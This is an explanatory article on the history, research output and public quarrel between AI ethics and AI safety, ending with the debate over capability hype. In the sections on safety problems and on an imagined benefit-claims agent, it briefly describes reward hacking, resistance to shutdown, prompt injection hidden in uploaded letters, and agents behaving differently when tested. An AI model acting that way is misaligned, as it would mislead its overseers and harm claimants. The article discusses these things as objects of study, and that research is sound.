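# AI Ethics and AI Safety: Their Differing Priorities and the Charge of Capability Hype

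## Where the two fields came from

AI ethics and AI safety are research fields that study how artificial intelligence can do harm and how people can prevent it. Researchers in AI ethics work mainly on injustice and other harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and environmental damage. Researchers in AI safety study how AI systems could fail, be misused or escape human control, especially systems more capable than today's. Capability means what a system can do, not how widely people use it or how much it changes the world. Much safety work starts from a concern with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

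The two fields share a goal, and for a while their members attended some of the same meetings, but since 2023 they have also quarreled publicly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) that this tension now influences which AI risks governments and firms prioritize or set aside.

### AI ethics

AI ethics drew on older scholarship about technology and society. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues write in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) that it gained momentum once AI systems in ordinary use began to cause harms that people could see and document.

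One of the best-known cases is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to score how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they faced new charges within two years. The program was wrong about black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but it more often overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had been labeled lower risk.

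Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the analysis, arguing that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both races. Both sides had a point. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and others soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that means the same thing for each group must produce unequal error rates. Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of fairness counts, even with more data.

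Two years later, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Two standard sets of test photographs had helped to hide the problem because lighter-skinned faces made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a balanced set of their own.

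*Gender Shades* appeared at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, at New York University in February 2018. According to the conference, which was renamed ACM FAccT in 2020, it grew out of a workshop series begun more than four years earlier, and its organisers expected over 450 people from computer science, law, the social sciences and policy. Google and Facebook Research were among the funders. Three weeks earlier, another new conference, on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), had sold out in New Orleans with over 300 registrations. These two conferences became the main venues of AI ethics.

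Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 did more than any other event to turn the field against the large AI companies. Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, was co-lead of Google's ethical AI team. On 2 December she announced that the company had forced her out, as MIT Technology Review reported in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff that she had offered to resign and that the company had accepted. Both sides agreed that she left after Google asked her to withdraw a research paper, according to Fortune (2020).

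*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, came out the following March at FAccT. It described the risks of building ever larger language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, and called such a model a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together without reference to meaning. The printed version lists four authors, one under the obvious pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In slides for a talk that September, Bender credited Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead at Google, and three other collaborators missing from the printed list. Large language models were central to Google's business. The episode led many in AI ethics to distrust companies' judgments about the risks of their own products, and they brought that distrust to the argument over extinction warnings.

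### AI safety

People have worried about machines outgrowing human control since the early days of computer science. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that anyone who gives a machine a purpose should be sure it is the purpose they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a feedback loop in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. For decades few people worked on these problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded an institute devoted to them in 2000.

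The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wide readership with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. Bostrom argued that such a system need not share human values, however intelligent it was, and that almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. People would therefore have to solve the alignment problem before building one. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is right. The fields disagree about which it should be. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, observe that safety researchers tend to treat alignment as a problem of control, while AI ethics researchers ask whose values and interests the system's objective represents.

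New institutions and funding followed within a few years. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists the main steps. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) recounts how the institute's conferences in Puerto Rico (2015) and at Asilomar in California (2017) brought the concern to mainstream AI researchers, several thousand of whom signed the Asilomar principles. Much of the other early money came from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. Some of its members accept longtermism, the view that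 effects on the far future matter enormously in deciding what to do now.

The technical agenda sounded far less dramatic. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley named five problems, and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because going through it is faster.
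- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** its owner cannot check every decision, so it must learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** it may try out new ways of mopping, but it should not try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- **Robustness to distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

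None of this requires a superintelligence, so an engineer with no interest in Bostrom's work could work on all five, and many did. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) opens by saying that no technical research agenda known to its authors discussed existential risk from AI at length.

AI companies hired safety researchers early. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with safety as a stated purpose, and by 2017 its safety researchers were publishing with those at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. In one joint project, they trained a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. A later version of that method helped turn raw language models into usable chatbots, including ChatGPT. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Safety researchers were working inside the firms that built the most capable systems at the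 same time as Gebru's departure was driving ethics researchers away from Google.

AI safety also organised itself differently from AI ethics. It had no independent conference in 2021, when *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described it as a nascent community that met in workshops at general AI conferences. In 2026 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone. Much of the discussion takes place in preprints, blog posts and online forums. In an ethnographic study of the community, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described close-knit networks with a shared jargon. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their work to warn about monoculture and heavy reliance on personal reputation.

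In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, both critics of AI safety, argued that the field descends from a cluster of futurist movements, including effective altruism and longtermism, which they connect to twentieth-century eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on their account and asks whom the field aims to save. The links between people and organisations are real, and they may explain why some questions interested the field's founders more than others. But they don't show whether a technical argument about loss of control is sound, and many people now work on safety without any tie to those movements.

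### What the names cover

The terms "AI ethics" and "AI safety" have never had fixed meanings. The first AIES conference, held in 2018 and now counted as a founding event of AI ethics, covered both fields. Its call for papers listed "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI" alongside fairness and transparency. According to AIES's *Program Guide* (2018), the sponsors included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute. The programme opened with a public panel on superhuman intelligence. The first session the next morning included a paper on incorrigibility, the tendency of an AI system to resist correction by its operators, and the session after that dealt with bias and fairness.

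"Safety" meant ordinary engineering reliability long before it meant averting extinction. Engineers applied the word to aircraft and medicines, and later to computer networks. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, or whether a system still works when its input is messy. They searched academic databases in November 2023 and left out the forums, so the review underrepresents the part of the field most concerned with existential risk. It still shows that much safety research does not depend on that concern.

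In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would go further and count any project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would include research on algorithmic bias. They concede that safety researchers often treat bias and privacy as marginal and reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes from future systems. Their proposal is about how people ought to use the term, which matters because it affects who gets invited as a safety expert when governments discuss AI safety.

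### The quarrel becomes public

The two communities disliked each other before the letters of 2023. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety, told an audience that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing. He said he had since learned that the two communities despised each other, and he compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in the Monty Python film. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, and the specialists' quarrel soon reached a mass audience.

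On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter whose signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed it, as did Musk and eventually more than 33,000 others, but no major laboratory paused. The letter was a departure for AI safety too, where talk of slowing AI down had been close to taboo until the previous year.

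The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* to support its claim that AI posed profound risks. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied that month. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify machine-made text and images, which they had raised themselves in 2021. But they accused the letter of fearmongering and hype about imaginary "powerful digital minds". They argued that companies were already causing the harms that mattered by exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted regulation that would force companies to disclose what they build and hold them accountable for the results. Roytburg and Miller cite support for the pause as common ground between the fields. Both sides did want to restrain the companies, but they gave nearly opposite reasons.

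The dispute also drew in politicians. When the US senator Chris Murphy tweeted about ChatGPT that something was coming and the country was not ready, AI researchers and ethicists accused him of indulging futuristic hype. He retorted that his critics were trying to shut people like him out of the conversation. The ethicist Wendell Wallach described the exchange with dismay in the Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023). Wallach, who had sat on the superhuman-intelligence panel at the first AIES, called himself a friendly sceptic about existential risk. He feared that a divided field would make it easier for vested interests to dismiss all ethical concerns.

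At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 500 people signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because those three had signed, critics could now ask why companies would advertise their own product as a threat to humanity, as well as call the warnings mistaken. Some concluded that the purpose was to distract. In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

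In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) describes how the two communities saw each other a year later. He expected each side to accuse the other of taking up all the attention, but found that the calls to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. In his experience, safety researchers hardly ever complained about ethicists' work, only about being told that their own was pernicious. Häggström openly sides with safety, and part of his evidence is what colleagues told him in conversation. He does record slights from the safety side, including a "snide remark" by Yudkowsky. A simpler explanation for the imbalance than the one he offers is that the two open letters had put extinction on the front pages, and researchers who already have the public's attention have little reason to ask others to be quiet.

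Häggström also proposed retiring two labels that both camps had used for years, "near-term" for the concerns of AI ethics and "long-term" for those of AI safety. In 2020 the most respected forecast had put the median date for transformative AI three decades away. By June 2024, he noted, estimates were often under ten years.

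## What each field studies, and how separate they are

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" describe the open letters of 2023 better than the research. Several groups of researchers have since counted what the two fields publish and who writes it, and most papers in either field have little to do with the public dispute.

### What the papers are about

The most detailed comparison, by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, covers 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. For ethics, they used the proceedings of FAccT and AIES from 2018 onwards, the year both conferences began. Safety has no such conference, so they combined the 383 papers from their earlier review with work from 35 laboratories and other organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. They then listed the risks and remedies each literature discusses and sorted the papers by them.

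Some concerns belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers write about people who cannot contest an automated decision, employers who manage workers by algorithm, firms that collect data without consent, and the unequal effects of AI on the environment. Safety researchers rarely cover these topics and write instead about agents that improve themselves or collude with one another, tampering with the reward signal a system learns from, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer.

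The two fields also use different methods. Ethics researchers involve affected people in the design of a system and study how disadvantages combine, as they do for black women. Safety researchers trace which internal components of a model produce which behaviour. Only they try to imagine the world after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do.

The counts don't fit either field's public image very well. In the ethics papers, bias in automated decisions came up 843 times, more than twice as often as any other risk. The energy use and carbon footprint of AI came up 14 times. The abuse of the low-paid workers who label data came up 16 times, although the critics of the pause letter had put worker exploitation near the top of their list. In the safety papers, the most common risk was poor modelling choices, which came up 282 times. Recursive self-improvement,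 Good's feedback loop of machines designing better machines, came up 37 times, resistance to being shut down 34 times, and the design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons 21 times.

This is partly because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh again counted research on ordinary reliability as safety and left out blog posts. No independent reader checked how they sorted the papers, either. But even with a large margin of error, extinction would still be a small part of what safety researchers publish in formal papers.

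Both fields work on interpretability, the effort to understand why a system produced a given output. An ethics researcher typically wants to know whether a person denied a loan gets an explanation she can act on. A safety researcher is more likely to look inside the model, hoping to monitor or control what it does.

Researchers in both fields worry about benchmarks, the standard tests used to score AI systems, for much the same reasons. Scores can be inflated, and test questions can leak into the training data. A test may also lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is said to measure. On the ethics side, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) complained that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they are supposed to measure. On the safety side, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that a tool meant to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true might only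 be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation.

Researchers in both fields also think that the rules for AI are inadequate and poorly coordinated between countries. Ethics researchers mostly want governance to settle who is liable when something goes wrong, while safety researchers mostly want it to keep systems reliable for as long as they are in use. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, ethics researchers ask who is accountable for them and safety researchers ask who might misuse them.

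The two fields' methods overlap most in the study of human values. Ethics researchers ask people from different backgrounds what they value and study where the answers conflict. Safety researchers build techniques that let a system infer what people want from their behaviour or from their ratings of its answers. The wording of the two literatures has also grown more alike, mainly because safety abstracts have come to resemble ethics abstracts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may account for part of this, since these tools make all scientific prose sound similar.

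### What counts as evidence

Researchers who share a topic may still disagree about how to study it. In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking the share on ethics. Of the safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics, which a computer can calculate without anyone studying users. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

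Silva and Oduro openly criticize AI safety, and their definitions explain some of the gap. They defined ethics as research on the harms that AI causes to people and groups, so most ethics papers would be expected to mention such harms. They also put each paper in a single category based on its title and abstract. The 94% figure is more informative because it does not depend on the definition of ethics.

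Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 experts to find the reasons. They described four imagined cases of harm and asked how useful it would be to study people rather than run a benchmark or a simulation. Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, clearly favoured studying people. Technical researchers also favoured it, but less strongly. All groups said they would like to do more research with people than they do, and the main obstacles were lack of time and money. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had given up on a $300,000 experiment with human participants.

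The disciplines hardly differed on how serious they considered the four cases, although the cases included both biased decisions and human extinction. This result is hopeful, but the sample favored agreement because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two fields together. Of the 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one research area.

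### An example: deciding benefit claims

Suppose a welfare ministry hands its disability claims to an AI agent, a system that acts on its own as well as answering questions. The agent reads application forms and medical letters, writes to claimants for missing papers, and approves or refuses each claim. Its developers trained it on a score that rises when it closes a case and falls when a claimant wins an appeal.

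An ethics researcher would start with the claimants. She would ask whether the agent wrongly refuses some groups more often than others, whether claimants can find out why they were refused and get an official to look again, who is liable for mistakes, and whether a state should automate refusals at all. To answer the first question, she would ask experienced caseworkers to re-decide a sample of old claims without seeing the agent's decisions, then compare wrongful refusals by race, sex, type of disability and first language. As the COMPAS dispute showed, somebody would also have to choose which error rates ought to be equal. She would interview claimants too, including people who gave up partway through and so are missing from the refusal figures.

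She would propose mostly institutional remedies. The ministry would have to give reasons in plain language, name a responsible official, guarantee human review, pay for outside audits and let disabled people help redesign the process. If none of that worked, she might tell the ministry to scrap the agent.

A safety researcher would start with the score, which rewards closed cases and few lost appeals. Neither guarantees correct decisions. The agent could score well by writing refusals so discouraging that nobody appeals, or by repeatedly asking for another document until people give up, which is called reward hacking. The researcher would also ask what happens when the law changes, or when a new illness produces medical letters unlike any in the training data, and whether the agent would obey an instruction that a claimant had hidden in an uploaded letter.

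He would gather evidence by building thousands of artificial claims with known right answers. He would plant hidden instructions in some of them. He would change one detail at a time in others to see whether the agent's stated reasons included the detail that changed its decision. He would also check whether the agent behaved differently when it had signs that it was being tested. His remedies would be mostly technical: a score based on expert review of sampled cases, a second system to monitor the first, a required human signature for any refusal, and a reliable off switch.

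Both researchers might find the discouraging letters, one through interviews and the other through tests. The one running tests could miss a serious problem, because an agent that faithfully applies a discriminatory rule may pass every test of whether it does what its designers intended. The other could audit last year's decisions and learn little about an agent that starts to misbehave after an update. The company that built the agent might not treat the unequal refusals as a safety matter. Leading developers have frameworks that set out when they will restrict a model, but Silva and Oduro note that most of these don't include discrimination as a trigger. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions.

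The remedies can also interfere with each other. If the safety researcher adds a filter that holds back odd-looking documents in case they contain hidden instructions, it will probably hold back foreign medical letters too, and migrants will wait longer for their money. Weidinger and colleagues reported a real case of this kind in 2021, in which methods for reducing toxic speech in language models had biased the models' predictions against marginalised groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the finding as a reason to study how the two fields' safeguards interact.

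### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the fields are by looking at who writes papers together. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 phrases typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics. The search found most of the relevant papers but also many irrelevant ones, so they used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to filter the 11,831 that remained, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113.

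Papers with only safety phrases counted as safety, those with only ethics phrases as ethics, and those with both as mixed. That gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Each author's label depended on the scores of all their papers. The method is crude, since it treats "testing" and "validation" as safety phrases and "transparency" and "copyright" as ethics phrases.

Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations joined people in the same field. That sounds very high, but some within-field collaboration would happen by chance. If a share p of authors work on safety and the rest, 1 − p, work on ethics, and they choose partners without regard to field, then both partners will be in safety with probability p² and both in ethics with probability (1 − p)². The expected share of within-field ties is therefore:

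p² + (1 − p)²

Roytburg and Miller labelled 1,233 of these authors as purely safety and 1,003 as purely ethics, so p is about 0.55. The formula then gives 0.304 + 0.201, meaning that roughly 51% of collaborations would stay within one field if authors mixed at random. A 60–40 split would give 52%, so the result barely depends on the exact proportions. Random mixing would leave about 49% of collaborations crossing between the fields, but only 17% did, about a third as many.

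The fields are separate, but 83.1% probably exaggerates how separate, because the calculation seems to leave out authors with a mixed record, who made up more than half of the total (2,328 out of 4,564). Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of ties involving safety authors stayed within safety and 68.2% of ties involving ethics authors stayed within ethics. For every 100 ties between the two fields, those rates imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591 ties, or 83.1%, stayed within a field. These numbers fit together only if every author counted was classed as either safety or ethics.

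Under the study's definitions, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author could never have written a paper together, because the paper's phrases would have given at least one of them a mixed record. The 17% of co-authorship ties between the two fields must therefore involve people with mixed records, whom the calculation assigned to one side rather than excluding them. The measure is also somewhat circular, because two people who write a safety paper together both move towards the safety label, which makes collaborators look more alike than the chance formula allows for.

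Roytburg and Miller also linked papers that shared an author. Of these links, 71.2% were between papers in the same field, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is the better guide to how separate the fields are, because a paper's label does not depend on which papers it is linked to.

Roytburg and Miller also say in their published abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the results behind that claim concern authors. The best-connected 5% of authors appear in 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains from safety to ethics. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the field labels among the same people, the figure was still 86.4%. This is because a few very prolific authors hold the network together, however it is divided.

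Their results on the distance between authors are also mixed. Among pairs of safety authors, 23.6% were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field. The cross-field figure would have been 21.5% if field labels had been assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were connected this closely, so an ethics researcher was on average slightly more likely to be within five links of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Some of the distance between the two fields comes from how scattered ethics researchers are.

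The study leaves out journals, preprints, the 2025 papers from two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and the 78% of authors who had only one paper in the collection. Co-authorship also misses cases where people read and use each other's work without writing together. Citations would capture some of these, but *What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong study of co-authorship within safety, did not use them because it is often unclear whether a citation is praise or criticism.

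Comparing AI ethics and AI safety with other neighbouring fields would help more than any of these fixes. Researchers tend to work with people in their own laboratory who have similar training, so computer vision and language processing might look just as separate. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than anyone else, which suggests that training as well as ideology contributes to the separation.

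### How often the fields answer each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked instead whether papers in one field discuss the other field at all. They had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement meant how directly the paper dealt with the other field's positions, and integration meant how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four combinations of high and low scores, which they call modes. Full texts were available for all but 19 papers.

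| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.97% | 94.81% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of papers, but the scores don't show whether the authors refused to engage with the other field. For example, an ethics researcher's paper on alignment gets the lowest engagement score if it doesn't discuss safety as a field. Most of the disengaged papers are narrow technical or empirical studies, and their authors may have had no reason to bring up the other field. About 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers mention the other somewhere, usually in passing.

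In compartmentalised coexistence, researchers include both sets of concerns in one paper but do not examine the disagreements between them. Huang and colleagues (2024), for example, used public deliberation as an alignment method by asking members of the public to help write the rules for a language model, but they hardly discussed what safety researchers fear. In critical bridging, researchers examine the disagreements and look for common ground. Many argue that alignment is partly a question of whose values a system should follow, and some propose ways to join the two fields.

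Radical confrontation means rejecting the other field's way of seeing the problem. On the ethics side, Raji and colleagues (2022) argued that worries about losing control of AI assume that the systems work, when many in use do not. Some on the safety side have argued that machines need to be stable and safe but don't need ethics of their own.

Ethics researchers confront the other field more often, as Häggström's impressions suggest. The difference between 1.48% and 0.34% is statistically significant, but the counts are small, at 26 papers and 6. Among papers that mention the other field at all, the rates are 5.5% and 0.9%. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not cover blogs, forums or social media, where people in both camps are much ruder than in conference papers, so their figures can't establish which side is more hostile overall.

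The language model's judgement is another weak point. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all 172 papers that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes, and 100 that it had called disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was at first a modest 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, so the higher figures are not fully independent. The check on disengagement was also small. If the model had misjudged just 1% of all the papers it called disengaged, another 34 would join the 163 in the rare modes.

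Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also assumed that every paper belongs to one field or the other. They set aside "sociotechnical AI safety", which applies social science to safety problems, because they considered the term's scope unclear. This may have left out some of the people most likely to work across both fields.

Papers that engage with the other field deal with moral reasoning more often than papers that don't. About 31% of the bridging papers and the same share of the confronting papers dealt with it, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the bridging or confronting papers dealt with making systems robust against attack, while 20% of the disengaged papers did. The papers that engaged also raised discrimination as a risk more often but used fairness methods less often, though both differences could be due to chance.

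A second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then recorded the position taken on each risk or remedy in the 163 papers. Nobody checked its work independently. Of 1,254 positions, 71% were endorsements, 26% were acceptance with conditions, and 1.4% were outright rejections. Among the confronting papers, 31% dealt with misleading claims about what AI can do or how safe it is, compared with 10% of the bridging papers and 6% of the coexisting ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that much of the open dispute is about how capable AI can become, and less of it is about the two fields' moral values.

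## The case that safety warnings rest on hype

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works at the company, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. By the end of the month, executives from several of the largest AI companies had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House.

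Many people in AI ethics regard such warnings as capability hype: claims about what AI can do, or soon will, that go beyond the evidence. Gebru told a Shanghai news site known in English as The Paper, in 澎湃新闻's *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), that the signing looked to her like a performance. The charge of hype is really five claims:

- The systems lack the abilities that the warnings attribute to them.
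- Critics who repeat the vendors' claims help to spread them.
- Talk of machines going rogue hides the people responsible.
- The warnings serve the companies.
- The warnings draw attention away from present harms, the ones AI already causes.

Critics usually make several of these claims together, and defenders of AI safety tend to answer the one they find easiest. But the claims need different evidence, and some could be true even if others were false.

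### Form without meaning

The claim about missing abilities comes mainly from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller distinguished the form of language, such as marks on a page or sounds in the air, from its meaning, which links that form to what a speaker wants to convey. They argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

They illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable and, without ever having seen dry land, learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in one islander's place. It manages small talk well enough. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus doesn't know what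 a bear or a stick is, so it can't give her a useful answer.

*Stochastic Parrots* applied the argument to large language models the following year. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues held that readers supply whatever meaning a model's output seems to have. People habitually infer what a speaker means, and they do the same with machine-generated text, although nobody meant anything by it. As a result, they can find a fluent false statement as trustworthy as a true one.

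Gebru still thinks this describes today's chatbots. She told 澎湃新闻 that companies have added a great deal to the early models, but the underlying mechanism is the same. Her interviewer had cited a case from the American press in which a US military patrol nearly boarded an ordinary merchant ship because a report wrongly said it was carrying nuclear material. An officer discovered just in time that an AI system had written the report. Gebru called the case an excellent illustration of a stochastic parrot.

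The case supports the warning about fluent falsehoods, but it is much weaker evidence about how capable the systems are, since human intelligence officers have also filed false reports about weapons.

The argument from form also has a limit that both sides tend to forget. Bender and Koller allowed that a system could learn some meaning if its training data tied words to something outside the text. Developers now train models on images and on the results of running the programs that the models write. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be useless against the bear, but today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Either the chatbots have picked up some meaning, or a system can get much further without it than Bender and Koller thought. Which of these is true may not matter much for safety, because a system that writes working code to break into a computer does the same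 damage whether or not it understands the code.

### Products that do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji and colleagues asked whether AI products do what their sellers promise, rather than whether the products understand anything. They opened with MIDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. It falsely flagged more than 20,000 people, one of whom, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy.

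"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" sorts the failures of AI products into four kinds. Some products attempt the impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. Some have engineering faults, and others fail once people use them outside the laboratory. In the remaining cases, the seller exaggerated or invented what the product could do.

Raji and colleagues criticized AI ethics as well as AI safety. An ethicist who asks whether a hiring program is fair to women may be assuming that it can pick good employees at all. They wanted people to check that assumption first, and pointed out that the law already has remedies for defective products and false advertising.

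Their evidence gives everyone a reason to ask for proof that a system works. But a fraud detector's failures are weak evidence about the most capable language models. An unreliable system can also be dangerous. Most of the accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* happen because a robot does its job badly, and a system that can break into computers but can't reliably follow instructions is more dangerous than one that can do neither.

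Critics also dispute who gets to supply the proof. In *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), Gebru said that her field was "corporate-driven and sloppy" and that researchers neglected basic practices such as keeping training data out of their tests. She does not accept statements by people from the big AI companies, including those who have left, until they publish papers with data and code that other researchers can check. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball similarly complains that journalists hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because they assumed that the people making the technology must know best.

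Gebru's rule is ordinary good practice for scientific results. Applying it to people who have just resigned would silence most whistle-blowers, because they can rarely publish their employer's data. It would be fairer to treat insiders' claims as a reason to investigate, and to wait for checkable results before believing them.

### Criticism that repeats the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay to describe "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A company announces that its product will transform the world. A critic accepts the claim but says the result will be terrible. The press reports the critic's alarm, which gives the company apparently independent confirmation that its product is powerful.

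Vinsel's examples included the documentary *The Social Dilemma* and Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism. He thought both uncritically repeated technology firms' boasts about how well they could steer people's behaviour. He also criticised academics who build careers on the ethics of technologies that may never arrive. The word therefore began as a criticism of technology ethics at least as much as of AI safety.

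In their book *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply the charge of hype to extinction warnings. They argue that "AI" is a marketing label for many unrelated kinds of automation, and that the boosters who promise paradise and the "doomers" who predict extinction both tell the public that all-powerful machines are coming. Bender and Hanna would rather people asked what each product automates, how it was tested and who benefits. They hold the companies' opponents to the same standard. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) discusses a panel on AI's existential threat that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted, which the programme notes called part of his "descent into doomerism".

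Hype usually fades when the product disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain why hype about this technology has lasted. He uses "deep hype" to describe promises that it will transform civilisation at an undefined future date. The term "artificial general intelligence" also has no agreed definition. Nobody can check such promises now, so investors and politicians stay interested.

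The same difficulty affects predictions of disaster. Hubinger's estimate at least has a number and a date, but if people are still here in 2036, that won't prove him wrong, since he gave it almost a 90% chance. Predictions of what a system will be able to do next year are much easier to test, and the argument about hype should focus on those.

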